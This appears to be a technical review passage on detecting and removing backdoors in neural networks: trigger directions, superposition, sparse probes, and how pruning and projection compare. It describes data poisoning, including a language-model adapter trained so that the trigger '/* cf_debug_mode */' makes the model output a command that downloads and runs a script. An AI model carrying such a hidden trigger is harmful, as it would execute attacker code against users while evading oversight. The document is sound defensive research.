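| Clean accuracy after weight orthogonalization | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 82.0 |

Weight orthogonalization, which covers every token and every layer, nearly always ended the attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point on average. Steering was weaker, especially on the class token alone. In that case the other tokens still carry the trigger's signal, and later attention layers can copy it back into the class token. Steering also depends on how much of the vector one adds and where, and Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune either for the best result.

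The edit reduced the ASR to below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, where one model kept an ASR of 53.9%, down from 99.5%. Other Blended models must also have kept a high ASR, because the 13 CIFAR-100 models averaged 15.9%, which is possible only if the Blended ones averaged more than 50%.

The same attack disappeared almost completely on CIFAR-10, where the average ASR was 0.3%, so no model can have kept an ASR much above 4%. Any difficulty in capturing a picture spread over the whole image with one vector therefore can't fully explain the CIFAR-100 result. The CIFAR-100 models may use more than one direction for the trigger, or the vector may have come from a poorly chosen layer.

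The drop in ASR also overstates some of the successes. In one CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN backdoor, the edit reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 0%, but recall on what appears to be the target class (the share of that class's own images that the network recognizes) fell from 90% to 0%. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%, because the target was one class in a hundred. In a BPP model, recall fell from 73% to 38%. In these cases, r probably encoded much of the target class as well as the trigger.

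There is independent evidence that a trigger's direction can be hard to tell apart from the direction toward the target class. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues measured how a trigger shifts the activations of each class of image. In the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, the shift was nearly parallel to the line from that class's mean activation to the target class's mean, and pointed toward the target. They use this line as a substitute when they don't know the trigger.

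The Tiny-ImageNet models show more clearly that the edit can remove the trigger's effect without removing the model's ability to recognize the target class. At the 10% poisoning rate, the edit reduced the ASR of the TrojanNN and SSBA models to below 1%, while recall on the target class fell only from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 90% for SSBA.

### Where the direction appears

Steering each layer in turn shows where in the network the trigger's signal reaches the class token. When the trigger is a fixed patch or a blended picture, the all-token vector produces a high attack success rate from the earliest layers. The class-token vector has almost no effect until late in the network, where its effect rises sharply over two or three layers.

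Karayalçin and colleagues explain this by noting that attention has moved little information between tokens in the early layers, so each token mostly represents its own patch. One patch might contain Hello Kitty's ear and another its bow. The network needs different features to recognize them, so no single vector represents the trigger at every position. The all-token vector instead contains a separate change for each position. It is technically one direction, but in a much larger space, and it can combine many unrelated detectors. Its success in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that the network has a unified representation of the trigger.

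Subtler image-wide triggers, such as those of WaNet, SSBA and BPP, reach the class token earlier. The network can detect their small changes in each patch separately, without first locating the patch in the image. In the SSBA models, the class-token vector starts to work at around the fifth or sixth layer, regardless of the training dataset. But for triggers that vary from image to image, the average difference in the first few layers doesn't match any one image well, and steering all tokens there gives a lower ASR than the original.

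The pattern held in two other kinds of vision transformer, DeiT-S and Swin-S, which Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned on poisoned Tiny-ImageNet data. They used the class-token vector in DeiT-S and the average over all tokens in Swin-S, which has no class token. These vectors worked only in the final few layers for BadNet, but from around the middle of the network for WaNet.

Convolutional networks show similar differences. Ahlers and colleagues averaged the trigger differences over 100 pairs of images, then subtracted the whole average from triggered activations at one of five points in the network. In the two-neuron example, this turns (6, 5) back into (3, 1), which projection doesn't do. But the same subtraction would turn a clean activation of (3, 1) into (0, −3), so the method needs a separate detector to pick out the triggered images first. The table shows the percentage of triggered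 CIFAR-10 images that an 18-layer network then classified correctly.

| Attack | No subtraction | After first convolution | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 91.8 |
| Blended | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 | 93.6 |
| WaNet | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 | 91.2 |
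| InputAware | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 | 91.3 |

A static trigger shifts the same positions in the same way each time, so a single vector can describe the shift from the start. WaNet's warping becomes a consistent shift only after the second block, and InputAware's varying triggers do so only after the fourth. A defender who tests only one layer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that one of these backdoors has no direction.

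Recovering the true label is a stricter standard than a low ASR, because a network can avoid the target class and still be wrong. In ten of 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, the best of the five points brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The largest gap was 13.4 percentage points, for InputAware on traffic signs.

Subtracting the average shift often works less well after the last block. Measurements by Amula and colleagues suggest that the trigger has by then moved each image from its own class's mean towards the target class's mean. If so, the shift differs from class to class, and a single average would fit none of them exactly.

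### Looking for the direction without the trigger

Karayalçin and colleagues needed full knowledge of the trigger to measure its direction, so a defender would have to reconstruct the trigger before using their weight edit. They did check whether a search that uses no information about the trigger would find the same direction.

Projected gradient descent looks for tiny changes to an image's pixels that make the network misclassify it. In a CIFAR-100 model with a BPP backdoor, this search sent 1,327 of 3,200 clean images to the target class. For those images, the resulting changes in activation in one of the middle layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the trigger direction, compared with 0.23 for images that ended up in other classes. This is good evidence that the direction is a property of the network and isn't just a product of averaging.

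It didn't work for BadNet. Only 243 images reached the target class, and in the same layer their changes had an average similarity of 0.05 with the trigger direction, no higher than for the other images. The search could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which isn't enough to draw a visible patch.

Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. If a trigger takes a shortcut to the target class, early layers might write directly along the vector that the final classifier uses to score that class. For each class i, with readout vector c_i, they computed c_iᵀW for the output matrices W of the early layers and added up the entries whose absolute value exceeded a threshold. They treated a class as suspicious if its score was far above the rest. The test takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It readily identified the target class in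 WaNet and BPP models, gave borderline results for SSBA, and didn't work for patch triggers such as TrojanNN's. They expect that an attacker who controls the training could evade it fairly easily.

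## How one direction can use many neurons

A trigger direction may lie along the axis of a single neuron, or it may combine hundreds of neurons in similar amounts. Projection works the same way in both cases, but pruning a few neurons removes most of the direction only if those neurons make up most of it. A layer's directions can be spread across many neurons because nothing aligns its features with individual neurons, or because it represents more features than it has neurons.

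### Counting the neurons in a direction

Counting the nonzero coordinates of a direction isn't much use, because almost every coordinate of a measured direction differs at least slightly from zero. The participation ratio gives more weight to large coordinates. For a unit vector v in a layer with d neurons, it defines the neuron spread:

neuron spread = 1 / (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + v_d⁴)

Since v has length 1, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, and each square is one neuron's share of the direction. If one neuron has the whole share, the spread is 1. If k neurons have equal shares of 1/k, the squared shares add up to k × 1/k² = 1/k, so the spread is k. The maximum spread is d, when all d neurons have equal shares. The direction (0.6, 0.8) from the two-neuron example has a spread of 1.85. A random direction has a spread of only about d/3, because some of its coordinates are larger than others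 by chance.

A vector with a low spread can still have much of its length outside its few largest coordinates. Suppose one neuron has half the share and 999 others divide the rest equally. The spread is 4, but removing the four largest coordinates leaves 71% of the vector's length.

The spread also depends on each neuron's scale. A ReLU network computes the same function if we divide one neuron's output by ten and multiply the weights applied to it by ten. Doing this to the second neuron in the example changes the trigger difference from (3, 4) to (3, 0.4) and the spread from 1.85 to 1.04, although the backdoor is the same. Tan and Shokri used much the same freedom to rescale when they shrank the activations of backdoor neurons.

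### When the neuron axes are special

How widely a direction spreads across neurons is informative only if the neuron axes differ from other directions. Inside an MLP or a convolutional layer, the nonlinearity makes them a privileged basis. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Training can favor putting features on separate neurons, since a ReLU can then cut off one feature without disturbing another.

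Experiments on image classifiers have given conflicting results about how strong this effect is. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* compared the held-out images that most strongly activated individual neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions. In both cases, the images seemed to share recognizable properties, such as a particular pen stroke in handwritten digits. The paper concluded that individual neurons were no better than random directions for studying a layer.

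Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) came to the opposite conclusion in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They used images with regions labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For each channel, they measured how much the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% overlapped with the regions labelled for each concept. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions' combined area. When they rotated a layer's activations at random, the match between channels and concepts could disappear, even though the rotated activations were just as useful for classification.

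The second experiment is more convincing, because the few images that activate a neuron most strongly can give a false impression of what it responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model for which 16 of the 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors".

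But Zhou and colleagues studied ordinary visual concepts, so a network might still represent a trigger along a mixture of channels. Their rotation experiment also shows that a layer can keep all its useful information while its individual neurons become hard to interpret.

In a transformer's residual stream, the axes should be arbitrary. Anthropic tested this on a 200-million-parameter language model whose stream had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which wouldn't happen if the axes were arbitrary.

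As a more general test, the researchers measured the kurtosis of each activation vector, which is high when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. If the axes were arbitrary, the kurtosis should be 3. It was far higher, but fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation. When a vector's coordinates average zero, its neuron spread is d divided by its kurtosis, so a kurtosis of 3 gives a spread of d/3, the same as for a random direction.

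The model didn't need these special axes. Rotating the stream after training barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations built in performed about as well as the original. The researchers ruled out layer normalization as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error, so the main suspected cause was the Adam optimizer. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why the training algorithm matters. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it with Adam and then undo the rotation, we get a different model than we would have without the rotation, whereas plain gradient descent gives the same model either way.

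A random direction in a 1,280-coordinate stream would have a spread of about 427, so a similar value for a trigger direction is expected and doesn't show that the network treats the trigger unusually. A much lower value could mean that the network represents the trigger in a few coordinates, or that the trigger slightly changes one of the coordinates with extreme values, which then dominates the difference.

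### Storing more features than dimensions

Even where the neuron axes are special, a layer may have too few neurons to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues used a very small network to show how features can share. Its input x is a list of features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct it:

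h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes the squared error Σ I_i (x_i − x_i′)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the reconstruction of a single feature:

x_i′ = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

The sum in the middle is interference from other features. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m such directions. Without the ReLU, the best solution is to represent the m most important features and ignore the rest. The ReLU makes negative interference harmless when feature i is absent, and a negative bias b_i can cancel small positive interference too.

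Elhage and colleagues trained this network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it represented only the two most important, along perpendicular directions. When they were active less often, it represented more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

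If the pentagon's five directions have length 1, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active with a value of 1, the five readings before the bias are therefore 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves zero for the inactive features and 0.69 for the active one, which is too low but still enough to identify it.

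The arrangement fails badly if two features that aren't neighbours are active together. Their sum points towards the feature between them, so the output contains that absent feature and neither of the active ones. Rare features can still share dimensions because they seldom appear together. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more are active on only 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is absent half the time.

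*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case, in which two on-or-off features f₁ and f₂ share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are on. If each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout can never recover more than half, however rare the features are. So a linear probe can perform poorly on a feature that the network's nonlinear later layers could recover almost perfectly.

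Superposition is harder to establish in a real network, because nobody has a complete list of its features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) measured it exactly in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but had to measure it indirectly in an image classifier. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and used its reconstruction error as a sign of how much superposition there was.

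In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries on the middle of the residual stream of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million directions, of which roughly 12 million were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. That is almost certainly far more than the number of dimensions in the stream. However, the researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so this isn't a count of the model's own features. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests. Superposition is a good explanation for what researchers see in language models, but its extent is still uncertain.

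### Spread-out features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers often use "distributed", "polysemantic" and "superposed" as if they meant the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues separate them:

- A feature is distributed if its direction combines several neurons. This is a property of one feature. The idea is old: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.
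- A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. This is a property of one neuron.
- A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. Showing this requires counting features across the whole layer.

The table shows how these properties can occur separately in a layer with two neurons. Like h in the toy model, this layer has no ReLU of its own, so its activations can be negative.

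| Arrangement | Neuron spread of each feature | Features per neuron | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features on the neuron axes | 1 | 1 | No |
| The same two features, rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 2 | No |
| Four features in opposite pairs on the axes | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Five features in a pentagon, one of them on an axis | 1 to 1.83 | 4 or 5 | Yes |

The second row is Shi and colleagues' example. A rotation makes both features distributed and both neurons polysemantic, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. The third row has superposition but no distributed features. Gurnee and colleagues give a more realistic version, in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The two kinds of text rarely mix, so later layers can determine from context which feature is present.

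Polysemantic neurons can also form when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which several features happen to start out on the same neuron and stay there through training.

A high neuron spread is therefore not evidence that a trigger is in superposition. If the layer is only rotated, a defender could in principle project out the trigger without changing any other feature, but projection also removes part of any feature whose direction overlaps with the trigger's.

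### Whether triggers are likely to be in superposition

A trigger seems like a good candidate for superposition because it is rare and is either present or absent. A trigger phrase in text is also a short sequence of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such sequences are unusually easy to superpose because only one sequence of a given length can end at any token, so their features never interfere by being active at the same place.

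"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. In the early layers, it found many neurons that responded to a phrase but not to either word when paired with a different one. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For "social security", adding the activations of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. A trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" is the same kind of feature, and a model could detect it in the same way.

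*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can detect a very large number of pairs of inputs at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of on-or-off inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are on. A later layer detects whether two particular inputs are both on by averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both.

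Suppose the inputs represent words, and 40 neurons receive both words of a trigger. If no other inputs are on, adding the trigger raises all 40 by 1 and leaves the rest at zero. The trigger difference is a single direction with a neuron spread of 40, and each of those neurons also helps to detect other pairs. Hänni and colleagues designed this network by hand. They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights can support similar readouts. This makes it more plausible that training could produce a similar network, but doesn't show that it does.

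There are also reasons to doubt that triggers are in superposition. In the toy model, whether a feature is in superposition depends on how rare it is in the training data, including the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens, but Tan and Shokri's white square appeared in 5% of the training images.

In the toy model, the most important features are also the last to lose their own dimensions as features become rarer. A trigger is important because a network that misses it gets nearly every poisoned example wrong. The trigger also always appears alongside ordinary features, such as the stop sign under a sticker, and features that occur together tend not to overlap in toy models. Zheng and colleagues' success in pruning a few outlying neurons suggests that triggers often have their own neurons in image classifiers.

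The idea that networks store triggers in superposition is a hypothesis. One could test it by training networks on data with different numbers of triggered examples, keeping the networks with similar attack success rates, and measuring how much each trigger direction overlaps with the directions of known ordinary features. If the hypothesis is right, triggers that are rarer in the training data should overlap more.

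Templeton and colleagues' results suggest that such triggers may be hard to find in practice. The rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a direction for it. A dictionary trained on ordinary text, in which the trigger never appears, would probably have no direction for the trigger.

### Counting neurons with sparse probes

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k neurons. Lowering k shows how few neurons are enough to detect a feature. Gurnee and colleagues did this for more than 100 features in seven language models, lowering k from 256 to 1. Because there are too many sets of neurons to try, they first kept the neurons whose mean activation differed most depending on whether the feature was present. They then trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and trained again. For small k, they could also use an optimization method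 that is guaranteed to find the best set among the neurons they had kept.

The number of neurons a sparse probe needs can be very different from the neuron spread. In the earlier two-neuron example with variances of 1 and 16, the best probe separates triggered from clean inputs by 3.2 standard deviations. The first neuron alone separates them by 3, so a probe that uses only that neuron detects the trigger almost as well, even though the trigger changes the second neuron more.

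A neuron can also detect a feature well without being important to the network. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that responded almost only to French text. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in their smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. Sparse probes tend to miss duplicate neurons. If five neurons carry the same signal, a probe can detect it using only one, but a defender has to find all five to prune it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating the search after removing the neurons already found.

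A probe may need several neurons because the feature it detects is a combination of other features, so needing several doesn't prove superposition. For example, three neurons that separately represent being alive, being female and playing soccer would together identify living female soccer players, though none could alone.

The count also depends on the examples without the feature. The "social security" neurons looked almost perfect until Gurnee and colleagues tested them on a wider range of text. A probe for a trigger phrase could go wrong in the same way if it is compared only against prompts with no added phrase. Including fake triggers, like those Lasnier and colleagues used, would make the test fairer.

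### Counting the directions a trigger uses

Neuron spread describes a single direction, so it doesn't show whether one direction is enough. To find out, we can put the trigger differences of many inputs into a matrix D, one per row, and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r. The square of σ₁ is the largest amount of the differences' total squared length that any one direction can hold. The square of σ₂ is the most that a second, perpendicular direction can add, and so on. The trigger rank is the smallest k for which

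(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²) ≥ 0.9

The 90% threshold is only a convention. Unlike the spectral signatures method, we don't subtract the mean first, because if the trigger shifted every input by the same vector, subtracting the mean would leave nothing to measure.

When the trigger moves every input by (3, 4), the rank is 1. If it instead moves half the inputs by (3, 4) and the other half by (4, −3), the rank is 2, and the two singular values are equal because the vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Projecting out the direction of the average difference, (3.5, 0.5), only reduces the length of each input's shift from 5 to about 3.5.

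Rotating the axes changes the neuron spread but not the trigger rank, and either number can be high while the other is low. For example, the 40 neurons that detect a two-word trigger give a spread of 40 and a rank of 1. Another trigger might switch on one of ten neurons, depending on the class of the image. If the classes are equally common and each neuron switches on by the same amount, each difference has a spread of 1, but the rank is 9.

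A high trigger rank doesn't prove that the backdoor needs all of those directions. The differences include everything the trigger changes, and later layers may use only a small part of it. Finding which directions matter still requires the removal test.

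## Why pruning and projection can disagree

Pruning and projection are most likely to give opposite results when a trigger direction has a high neuron spread and a trigger rank of 1. We can calculate how far apart the results are in a small made-up layer.

### A layer with 64 neurons

Suppose a layer has 64 neurons. On clean inputs, their activations average zero and vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The trigger adds 8v to the activation vector a, where v is a unit vector, and later layers carry out the attack whenever v·a exceeds 5. If the activations are Gaussian, the attack occurs on 99.9% of triggered inputs and on fewer than one in a million clean ones.

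If v is the axis of a single neuron, the trigger raises that neuron's activation by 8 and leaves the other 63 unchanged. Pruning that neuron makes the reading zero on every input, which ends the attack. Projecting out v is the same operation, so the two tests agree.

Now suppose that every coordinate of v is 1/8. The trigger raises each neuron by only 8 × 1/8 = 1, or one standard deviation, but v·a still rises by 8. A defender guessing whether the trigger was present would be wrong 31% of the time using one neuron, but only about once in 30,000 inputs using v·a.

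Each neuron contributes 1/8 to the triggered reading, so pruning m neurons lowers its average from 8 to 8 − m/8. Pruning 25 neurons brings the average below the threshold of 5, but 44% of triggered inputs still exceed it because the readings vary. The defender has to prune 37 neurons to get the ASR below 1%.

The last column of the table shows the damage to a clean feature that is as spread out as the trigger. The feature's direction w is 1/8 on half the neurons and −1/8 on the other half, which makes it perpendicular to v. Pruning m neurons removes m/64 of the feature's reading.

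| Edit | Average triggered reading | ASR | Loss of the clean feature's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Prune 5 neurons | 7.4 | 99.3% | 8% |
| Prune 10 neurons | 6.8 | 97% | 16% |
| Prune 25 neurons | 4.9 | 44% | 39% |
| Prune 37 neurons | 3.4 | 0.6% | 58% |
| Project out v | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A better ranking of the neurons wouldn't help, because the trigger affects them all equally. Pruning can also make perpendicular features interfere with each other. If all 25 pruned neurons come from the half where w is positive, the trigger lowers the clean feature's reading by about 3.1, although it had no effect on that reading before pruning.

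Projection leaves the clean feature unchanged only because w and v are perpendicular. If their cosine similarity were c, projection would remove a fraction c² of the feature's reading. Overlap does occur in practice. Kim and colleagues found that backdoor directions in language models overlap with the directions that make the models refuse harmful requests.

The result also depends on how much stronger the trigger is than it needs to be. If the trigger adds a vector of length L and the threshold is T, the defender has to remove a share 1 − T/L of v's squared length to bring the average down to the threshold. With L = 8 and T = 5, this share is 3/8. If the threshold were 7, pruning nine neurons would bring the average below it, but the attack would have succeeded on only 84% of triggered inputs even without pruning. To survive the pruning of a few neurons, a backdoor therefore needs both a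 direction spread over many neurons and a trigger stronger than the threshold requires.

### Wider layers and uneven directions

In a layer with d neurons, a trigger of length L spread evenly over all of them shifts each neuron by L/√d standard deviations, while the shift along v is still L. With 4,096 neurons and L = 8, each neuron shifts by 0.125 standard deviations, 1/64 of the shift along v. To bring the average reading below 5, the defender now has to prune 1,537 neurons. That is still three-eighths of the layer, so the damage to an equally spread clean feature is about the same as before. But detecting the shift in a single neuron takes d times as many examples as detecting the shift along v with the same confidence.

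Real directions are rarely this even. For a direction with neuron spread s, the largest coordinate is always between two limits:

1/√s ≤ max |v_i| ≤ 1/s^(1/4)

Both limits follow from the definition of neuron spread, which makes the fourth powers of the coordinates v_i add up to 1/s. That sum can't be smaller than its largest term, which gives the upper limit. Because the squares add up to 1, the sum also can't exceed the largest v_i², which gives the lower limit. With L = 8 and s = 64, the neuron that the trigger moves most shifts by between 1 and 2.8 standard deviations. Rules for detecting a few neurons with very large shifts, such as those of Zheng and colleagues, would detect little.

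The factor of √d applies when the neurons vary independently. If instead every pair of neurons in the 64-neuron layer had a correlation of 0.1, clean activations would have a standard deviation of 2.7 along v, and the trigger would shift the reading by about 3 standard deviations instead of 8. The trigger would be harder to detect, but projection would still remove all of it.

### Few neurons means few directions, but not the reverse

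The disagreement in the example can't occur the other way round, at least if the defender knows which neurons and directions to remove. The matrix D of trigger differences has one column per neuron. If the trigger changes only k neurons, only those k columns of D can be nonzero. A matrix's rank can't exceed its number of nonzero columns, so D has rank at most k.

The reverse doesn't hold. D has rank 1 whenever every row is a multiple of the same vector v:

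D = c vᵀ

Here c lists how far the trigger moves each input along v. Column i is zero only if v_i is zero, so a rank-1 matrix can involve any number of neurons from 1 to d. In the spread-out version of the example, D has rank 1 and all 64 columns are nonzero.

Pruning k neurons is the same edit as projecting out their k axes, so if pruning them ends an attack with acceptable damage to the network's other behavior, the projection does too. But when projecting out one direction ends an attack, there may be no small set of neurons whose pruning would also end it.

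A backdoor can also be neuron-localized without being direction-localized. In the earlier example of a trigger that switches on one of ten neurons, pruning all ten removes the backdoor, but projecting out any single direction doesn't.

### When the average difference is zero

The rank argument shows that suitable directions exist, but the defender still has to find them. The usual method, averaging the trigger differences, can miss a backdoor that uses a single neuron.

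Suppose that the trigger raises one neuron by 6 on half of all inputs and lowers it by 6 on the other half, perhaps depending on whether a photograph shows a daytime or a night-time scene. Clean activations again average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Later layers carry out the attack if the neuron is above 3 or below −3, which a network can compute with two ReLUs:

ReLU(a − 3) + ReLU(−a − 3) > 0

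The attack succeeds on 99.9% of triggered inputs and 0.3% of clean ones. Pruning the neuron stops the attack, but the average trigger difference is (6 − 6)/2 = 0. On a finite sample, the average would be a small vector of noise and any side effects the trigger has on other neurons. After scaling to length 1, it would look like any other direction, and projecting it out would probably not affect the attack.

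Pruning finds this neuron only if the ranking doesn't depend on the same average. A ranking by the change in each neuron's mean activation, like the one in Neural Cleanse, would give it a score of zero, so it would be pruned last. The sensitivity score of Zheng and colleagues would rank it first, because removing it removes the whole attack.

By the earlier definitions, this backdoor is neuron-localized but not direction-localized. The neuron's axis passes the addition and removal tests but fails the separation test, because triggered inputs don't have a larger component along it on average. The trigger rank is still 1. A defender who took the top singular vector of D without subtracting the mean would recover the axis, because the squares of the +6 and −6 rows add instead of cancelling.

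Training a linear probe doesn't solve the problem. *LEACE* (2023) proves that two groups have equal mean activations exactly when, under every convex loss, no linear classifier can beat one that ignores the activations. The result covers the logistic loss commonly used to train probes.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a nonlinear classifier may still tell the groups apart, and that some linear scores can rank one group above the other. Suppose the trigger raises a neuron's activation by 2 on three-quarters of inputs and lowers it by 6 on the rest. The average change is zero, but a randomly chosen triggered input has a higher activation than a randomly chosen clean one 69% of the time.

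In an all-to-all backdoor, the shifts that the trigger causes in activations could cancel out across classes. Amula and colleagues found that an ordinary trigger moves activations in the late layers from the mean of the image's own class towards the mean of the target class. If an all-to-all trigger does the same, the shifts form a closed loop, from class 1 to class 2 and so on back to class 1, and they add up to zero when the classes are equally common.

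Zheng and colleagues removed a backdoor of this kind by pruning a few neurons. Taking an average difference late in the same network might have found nothing, but taking it in earlier layers would probably have given a useful direction, because the network must detect the trigger before combining it with the class.

### A direct comparison on a poisoned adapter

Fu and Gao tested pruning and projection on the same backdoored model. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, and trained an adapter that adds an update BA to each of its 168 attention and MLP weight matrices. A compresses the input to eight numbers, called channels, and B expands them into an output. They trained the adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned instructions ended in `/* cf_debug_mode */`, and their answers contained a command that downloads and runs a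 script. After training, the trigger worked on all 12 test prompts. Setting every B to zero reduced the ASR to 0%, so the backdoor was entirely in the adapter.

They compared three edits and applied each one to all 168 updates:

- Fine-Pruning removes the channels with the lowest activation, which is the ranking rule of Liu and colleagues.
- ANP-style pruning removes the channels most sensitive to the trigger. It takes its name from Adversarial Neuron Pruning.
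- Projection uses 72 trigger differences from 12 prompts with six suffixes each. It subtracts their mean, takes the top singular vector u and replaces B with (I − uuᵀ)B.

The main ASR in the table comes from 240 queries, made by adding 20 different suffixes to each of the 12 prompts. The second ASR comes from 1,000 queries based on 50 prompts that were not used to find the direction. Fu and Gao report how much each edit reduced the length of B, treated as one long vector. The last column converts this reduction into a share of B's squared length.

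| Edit | Removed per update | ASR, 240 queries | ASR, 1,000 queries | Share of B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.4% | 70.3% | 0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 1 channel | 49.2% | – | 12% |
| ANP-style | 1 channel | 28.7% | – | 13% |
| Projection | 1 direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34% |
| Random pruning | 2 channels | 5.4% | – | 25% |
| ANP-style | 2 channels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25% |
| Fine-Pruning | 4 channels | 0.0% | 0.1% | 50% |

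Removing a single direction by projection stopped the attack, but pruning a single channel did not. Fu and Gao conclude that the backdoor was distributed over several channels. But projection also removed nearly three times as much of B. The chosen direction accounted for about a third of B's squared length, while one channel accounted for about an eighth, as we would expect if the eight channels were roughly equal.

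Some of projection's advantage comes from making a larger edit. With two channels, ANP-style pruning also reached 0.0% and changed the weights less than projection did. But choosing the number of channels required testing different numbers on triggered queries. Fu and Gao say projection's advantage is that it needs no such tuning, not that it changes the weights least.

Pruning also compared well with projection on a second adapter trained to begin ordinary answers with a fixed header. Projection and four-channel Fine-Pruning both reduced the attack success rate from 25.0% to 0.0%. The header still appeared in 47 of 50 answers after pruning and in 43 after projection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

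The result for random pruning is hard to interpret because the exact trigger could still have worked every time. Only one of the 20 suffixes is the exact trigger. The others include near copies, such as `# cf_debug_mode`, and unrelated text, such as `hello`. The exact trigger accounts for 12 of the 240 queries, and an ASR of 5.4% means that 13 succeeded. Before any defence, the 3-billion-parameter version of the model had an ASR of 100% on the exact trigger and 5.4% on the 240 queries. An ASR of 0.0% doesn't have this problem, because it means that all 240 queries failed, including the 12 with the exact trigger.

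It is also unclear how specific the projected direction was to the trigger. Fu and Gao got the same 0.0% ASR when they computed it from polite phrases such as "thank you". They explain that the differences pass through B, which stretches some directions more than others, so almost any suffix produces a difference close to the direction B stretches most. The median cosine similarity with that direction was 0.92 for polite phrases and 0.88 for a set that included the real trigger. Removing the adapter's largest singular component, without measuring any differences, also brought the ASR to 0.0%, though it changed the weights more.

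The backdoor evidently depended on the adapter's main output direction, but much of the adapter's ordinary behaviour may have depended on it too. As a control, Fu and Gao projected out random directions, which left an ASR of 72.9%. This control is weak because a random direction in the 896-dimensional output space has less than 1% of its squared length within the eight dimensions the adapter can write to, so removing it hardly changes the adapter. A random direction within those eight dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

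Fu and Gao could subtract the mean from the trigger differences without losing the signal only because the six suffixes affect the adapter differently.

"One direction" in this experiment means a separate direction for each of the 168 updates. When Fu and Gao used one shared direction for all updates with the same output size, the ASR fell only to 24.2%, or 9.6% in a norm-matched version. They compared pruning with projection on only one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Projection alone also brought the ASR to 0.0% on four other models, but it failed on Spark-X2.6-4B.

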